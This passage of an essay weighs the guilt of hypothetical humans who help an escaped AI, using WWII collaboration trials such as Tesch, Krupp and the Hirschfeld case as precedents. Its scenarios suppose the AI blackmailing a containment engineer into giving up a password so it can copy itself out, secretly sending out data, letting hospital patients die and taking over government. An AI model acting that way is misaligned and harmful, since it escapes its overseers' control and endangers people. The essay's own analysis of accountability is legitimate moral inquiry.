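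Joachim Drosihn, the technician at Tesch's firm, is a poor match for the technician in the factory, who could stop helping at any time. The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, said that if Drosihn could neither influence nor prevent the supply of gas to Auschwitz, knowing how it was used would not make him guilty.

He is closer to Weinbacher, who had full control of the firm when Tesch was travelling, up to 200 days a year. The judge advocate acknowledged that there was no direct evidence Weinbacher knew how the gas was being used at Auschwitz. He also asked whether a man who earned a commission on profits would have constantly monitored one of the firm's less profitable activities. The prosecution relied instead on "the general atmosphere and conditions of the firm", and the court sentenced Weinbacher to death.

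That is a very weak basis for an execution, and nobody should convict the technician on atmosphere alone. But the extraordinary fee, the hidden machines and the missing switch are better evidence against him, because they all suggest that he suspected a serious crime.

He might say that he suspected tax evasion, not an attack on hospitals. If that is true, he should not answer for the deaths as if he had planned them. He is still to blame, because someone evading tax has no obvious reason to remove a shutdown switch, and he would have risked at most a well-paid job by asking about it. He should forfeit the whole payment, lose the right to work in data centres for some years, and serve a short prison sentence.

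Drosihn's case also shows why courts need options between prison and no action. Lernwerkstatt Neuengamme's *Tesch & Stabenow Case* (2017), a German exhibition panel, states that he had visited several concentration camps and taught courses for the SS. At his trial he denied teaching the SS but said he had seen things in the camps that were contrary to human dignity. After his acquittal he returned to the firm as a partner. The acquittal was right if he had no influence over sales, but a ban on working with poison gas would have been reasonable. Such a ban would need its own fair hearing, or prosecutors would be tempted to use it whenever their evidence was too weak for a conviction.

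### The engineer

An engineer at the company that built the AI works on the team that is supposed to contain it. Before its escape, the AI discovers that he faked his degree. It threatens to tell his employer within the hour unless he gives it a password that will let it copy itself to outside computers. He gives it the password and tells nobody for three weeks.

He was under real pressure, like the men who joined the Milice to avoid being sent to work in Germany. But the threat was not inevitable under the Nuremberg test, because he could have gone straight to the security team. He would probably have lost his job, but the AI would have stayed where it was.

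The trial of the Krupp armaments firm's directors suggests another test, which compares the harm a helper feared with the harm others suffered. The directors said they had used forced labour because the state would have punished them severely for refusing. In a page of the judgment reproduced in Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal*, the judges replied that even in a concentration camp the directors would have been no worse off than the thousands of people they exposed to starvation and air raids. They also pointed to the difference in numbers. Used alone, this test would be too harsh, since few people would choose a concentration camp to spare strangers the same fate. But it is a useful check on weaker excuses, such as that of the engineer, who feared disgrace while other people died.

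His position makes his conduct worse, because the company had trusted him to guard the system. He should never again hold a job with access to powerful AI, and he should go to prison, though for less time than if he had sold the password. A court might also consider that he had less than an hour to decide, though that does much less to excuse his three weeks of silence afterward.

### The executive

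The head of a delivery company uses a copy of the AI to run her warehouses. Her security staff tell her that it is sending data to unknown computers and advise her to shut it down. Doing so would probably bankrupt the firm and eliminate 4,000 jobs. She orders another review, tells neither the authorities nor her customers, and keeps the system running for four months, during which the AI uses the firm's computers in its attacks.

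Her case resembles that of the Belgian industrialists who followed the Galopin policy. Her best defence, like theirs, is that people needed the jobs and that she did not know for certain that the system was dangerous. Many Belgians found this argument persuasive after the war. Workers rarely turned against employers who had only kept their factories open, and were much angrier with managers who had pushed them to produce more.

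Belgian prosecutors and judges were less sympathetic. Luyten's *The Belgian Economic Elite and the Punishment of Economic Collaboration* describes how they rejected the political role that business leaders had assumed by writing their own code for producing for Germany. This objection is stronger against the executive, because her government was still in office and she could have contacted it. Galopin could at least say that ministers had asked him to look after the economy as they fled.

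She might add that the AI would have found other computers anyway. Tesch's lawyer similarly argued that the SS would have achieved its aims by other means, but the court still convicted Tesch. If suppliers could excuse themselves by pointing to other possible suppliers, none of them would be responsible.

The executive should also be careful about claiming she had no choice. The Krupp judges noticed that the directors said they had to obey the state, but also said they had defied the Gestapo to protect their workers. The defence claimed, for example, that the firm had fully backed a company doctor who did not want to carry out a Gestapo order to interfere with the pregnancies of women from the east. If the executive says she imposed limits on the system against her board's wishes, she can hardly say the board left her powerless to shut it down.

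Her guilt begins only with the warning, though. *United States v Krupp* (1948), a law report on the same trial, summarises why Judge Anderson rejected the charge of a conspiracy that supposedly began in 1919, when Gustav Krupp secretly set out to preserve the firm's ability to make arms. Anderson thought this decision much too remote from any concrete plan for the war that began twenty years later. Similarly, the executive did nothing wrong by buying a lawful system that later turned out to be misaligned.

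She should forfeit her pay and bonuses for the four months after the warning, lose the right to run a company, and go to prison for close to three years, or longer if she knew about the hospitals.

The executive might not serve her full sentence. The Krupp judges passed sentences of nearly three to twelve years and ordered the confiscation of Alfried Krupp's property, but in 1951 the American High Commissioner freed him and gave the property back. Baars, in *Capitalism's Victor's Justice*, connects the early release of Germany's convicted industrialists with the rapidly changing international situation. A government that badly needed the executive's warehouses might be lenient with her too.

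### The believer

The believer thinks people have governed the world badly and that the AI would do better, and he has published essays saying so for years. After the AI escapes, he reads about the deaths in the hospitals but still offers his help, for which he takes no money. He rents storage space for its machines, moves a copy of it abroad, and lies to the inspectors who come looking.

Like Léon Degrelle, who went to the Eastern Front with his own legion, he runs serious risks for his cause, so there is little doubt that he is sincere. He can argue that he hoped to spare humanity a great deal of suffering. But the only evidence he had about how the AI treated people was that it had let hospital patients die to gain power.

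His essays should have no legal consequences. He should be punished for what he did afterwards with a long prison sentence and a permanent ban on working with AI systems. His sentence is longer than the technician's because he knew exactly what he was helping and continued after people had died. It would be just as long if he had done the same things without believing in the cause.

### The official

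The official ran the country's food ministry before the AI took control. The AI leaves her in her post because replacing her would be harder. She rations food fairly, and nobody starves.

Her closest counterpart is Hans Max Hirschfeld, the Dutch civil servant who took charge of the economy and the food supply when his government fled to London in 1940. De Bruin, in *Dr. Hans Max Hirschfeld, man zonder moreel kompas?*, credits him with helping to delay shortages. In September 1944 the government in exile called a rail strike, and the Germans retaliated with a ban on transport that left the west of the country short of food and fuel. Hirschfeld negotiated with the Germans and organised a fleet of barges to bring supplies. De Bruin is sure that many more people would have died in the famine that winter without the fleet.

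After the war, a purge commission praised Hirschfeld for keeping most Dutch people reasonably supplied until late 1944, but criticised him for failing to see the moral value of the resistance. According to Renders in *Laveren tussen loyaal en formalistisch*, the authorities cleared him and honourably discharged him at his own request. He later oversaw Marshall Plan aid for the Dutch government.

Historians still disagree about whether Hirschfeld should have stayed. De Keizer, in *Hans Max Hirschfeld. De juiste man op de juiste plaats…?*, considers him an unforgivably self-willed economic collaborator, partly because he refused to consult the underground political leaders who could have advised him. She reports that Hein Klemann, an economic historian, thought the food situation too precarious for him to leave. Meindert Fennema argued in 2001 that the deportation of the Jews in 1942 obliged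 Hirschfeld to resign, even if that meant more hardship. But his 2007 biography of Hirschfeld largely accepts Hirschfeld's claim that staying saved the population from famine.

The harshest reply to the official comes from Loe de Jong, who wrote the standard Dutch history of the occupation. A former colleague of Hirschfeld's had argued that even the resistance needed to eat. De Jong answered that if living standards had fallen sooner, more people might have resisted sooner. He may have been right about the Netherlands, but it would be cruel to expect an official to let people go hungry in the hope that they will rebel. The argument is also weaker against an AI, because Germany needed healthy Dutch workers, while an AI that could do without human labour might have no need to keep people fed.

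She should therefore face no action for distributing food. If she knew that the AI was killing people elsewhere, Fennema's earlier argument would be stronger, but she would still have a good answer to it as long as her own work did not contribute to the killing. A public inquiry might reasonably examine her conduct before the new government gave her another senior post.

### The six verdicts together

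| Helper | Closest historical type | Best defence | Main reply | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | Ordinary wage worker | She knew nothing and had no reason to ask | The AI depended on errands like hers | No action |
| Technician | Weinbacher, Tesch's deputy | He suspected only a minor crime | The fee and the secrecy pointed to something worse | Forfeiture, exclusion and short prison sentence |
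| Engineer | Milice recruit avoiding the labour draft | The AI threatened him and gave him an hour | He could have told the security team | Exclusion and reduced prison sentence |
| Executive | Industrialist following the Galopin policy | She protected jobs and the danger was uncertain | She hid a warning from a government that could have acted | Forfeiture, exclusion and prison for about three years |
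| Believer | Collaborationist such as Degrelle | He sincerely expected a better world | He knew that people had already died | Exclusion and long prison sentence |
| Official | Hirschfeld | People would have gone hungry without her | Her work made the AI's rule easier to bear | No action |

A real public might rank these people differently. In Belgium, crowds attacked shopkeepers and returning volunteer workers more often than industrialists, largely because the crowds knew these people and had felt the effects of their actions. The courier would be in a similar position. Her name is in the app's records and her neighbours may have seen her deliver the box, while the executive's decision is in meeting minutes.

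### Changing one fact at a time

Each row of this table changes one fact in the original story and leaves the rest as it was.

| Changed fact | Original response | New response |
|---|---|---|
| The technician reports the AI before any attack | Forfeiture, exclusion and short prison sentence | Forfeiture only |
| The technician reports it only once it is losing | Forfeiture, exclusion and short prison sentence | The same, with a slightly shorter sentence |
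| The courier receives a clear warning and carries on | No action | Forfeiture and short prison sentence |
| The official hands over names | No action | Exclusion and long prison sentence |
| The AI credibly threatens to kill the engineer's daughter | Exclusion and reduced prison sentence | No punishment |

If the technician goes to the police after two weeks, they can switch off the servers before anyone dies. His report changes the verdict so much because it reduces the harm as well as improving his later conduct. It shouldn't matter whether he reported out of conscience or only to get leniency. He should still return the money so that he doesn't profit from taking it.

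A helper who reports the AI only when it is plainly losing deserves much less credit than one who reports it earlier. He deserves a little, because his report might help the police find the last few machines. But the patients are already dead, and by then he has more to fear from the police than from the AI.

The courier's warning would have to be specific. A news story about AI systems sometimes hiring couriers would not be enough, because it would apply to almost any delivery. Suppose instead that the police write to her, name the warehouse, and explain that an AI is using it to attack hospitals. She has done nothing wrong if she stops then, but she is an accomplice if she makes ten more deliveries because the money is good.

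The courier could not rely on the rule that led to Drosihn's acquittal, even if the AI could replace her within minutes, because she would be making the deliveries herself. Drosihn did not sell the gas, and the judge advocate said he may have had no power over the people who did.

Giving the AI names changes the verdict on the official the most. Suppose the AI asks her for its opponents' addresses, which she can find in the ration records. She hands them over knowing what will happen to these people, and hired guards take them away. She is then an informer as well as an official, and Danish law allowed the death penalty for informers whose victims died or were deported.

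She would probably say that if she refused, the AI would replace her and the food might stop. Fennema gave a good answer to this in 2001, when he argued that weighing the interests of the non-Jewish population against cooperation with such a monstrous programme was itself inhuman. She could also have refused this one order and kept distributing food, much as the mayors in Brussels refused to hand out yellow stars. If the AI then removed her, she would not be to blame for any hunger. A credible threat to kill her would count in her favour, but she would need to show that she gave the AI as little as she could.

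An official may move gradually from feeding people to helping persecute them. De Bruin notes that Hirschfeld's ministry refused in the autumn of 1940 to help remove Jews from business. That November he shared responsibility for carrying out a German order to dismiss Jewish civil servants, although a separate research bureau hired those from his trade department and received much of its work from the department. Later, according to Renders, he agreed to a second ration card, which made life harder for people in hiding. None of these acts helped persecution as plainly as handing over a list of names would have. The Dutch government's 1937 instructions didn't help him decide what to refuse either, because, as De Keizer points out, they didn't ban cooperation with racist policies.

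Similar instructions for an AI takeover could say that officials may keep ration records but must collect only the information rationing requires and must not let anyone use the records to find people. The official could then destroy some of the records before the AI asked for them.

How much the engineer is to blame depends largely on the threat. If the AI had already killed someone else's child to prove that it could, and he had no safe way to call for help, he had no fair chance to refuse. His employer might still move him to another job, but not as a punishment.

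In these examples, knowingly causing grave harm changes the grade most, followed by gaining knowledge while still free to stop, and then by changing sides late. This order is rough because the examples don't vary these factors by equal amounts. For instance, the grade of a courier who ignored one warning and made one more delivery would change much less than the official's does.

### Is the believer worse than someone who did it for money?

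Suppose a smuggler does everything the believer did, with the same knowledge, but for a large fee. The historical record is inconsistent about which of them is worse.

The Allied categories for judging Germans put profiteers in the same class as political activists. Norwegian courts imprisoned the party's supporters more often than profiteers, partly because of when the trials took place. But the courts gradually came to view the motives of Eastern Front volunteers more kindly.

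The Krupp trial explains part of the conflict. Judge Anderson thought it at least plausible that Gustav Krupp's decision of 1919 had been "a calculated business risk". The firm later sought orders from other governments as well as Germany's, and insisted on profits even during the war. Anderson saw this as a reason to doubt that Krupp had shared a criminal plan. But the tribunal still convicted the firm's directors of plunder and for their treatment of forced labourers. A desire for money can be evidence that someone did not share another party's aims, but it does not excuse the harm he knowingly causes.

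The believer and the smuggler should therefore receive the same prison sentence. Someone could argue that the smuggler is worse because he did not even think he was doing good, or that the believer is worse because he wanted the AI to rule everyone, while the smuggler only wanted to be paid. I would not trust a court to weigh these arguments against each other, and it doesn't need to. It can confiscate the smuggler's fee and give the believer a longer ban on working with AI, since the believer is more likely to help the next system without pay.

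Equal sentences would also close the gap in American law through which the smuggler might escape a charge of aiding the AI.

### Should membership of a pro-AI group count?

Suppose the courier also belongs to an association of 20,000 people who want AI systems to have a larger say in government. Membership could make her guilty under a law like Norway's, even though she knew nothing about the box, but under one like Denmark's it would matter only if she had led the association.

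Joining Quisling's party once it was the only legal one was a fairly clear sign of support for the occupation, but joining a pro-AI association would rarely be as clear a sign of support for an escaped AI. Some members might want an AI to replace parliament, while others might want better software in the tax office or have joined because a friend did. Few would have a particular escaped system in mind.

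Membership can still be useful evidence. At Tesch's trial the prosecution produced his SS subscription card, and his lawyers replied that it did not prove he had been an active member. The card might help to show whom Tesch knew and what he was likely to have heard, but he was charged with supplying gas knowing that it would be used to kill people. Similarly, a court could consider the association's messages to its members if the courier had learned from them what was in the warehouse.

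Evidence of membership calls for particular caution when an AI is involved, because the AI could easily add names to an online membership list, perhaps to look popular or to discredit its opponents.

Denmark's approach is therefore better, but leading such an association should not be an offence if it only campaigns. If its treasurer pays for the believer's storage space, knowing what is inside, prosecutors can charge her with making that payment without relying on her membership.
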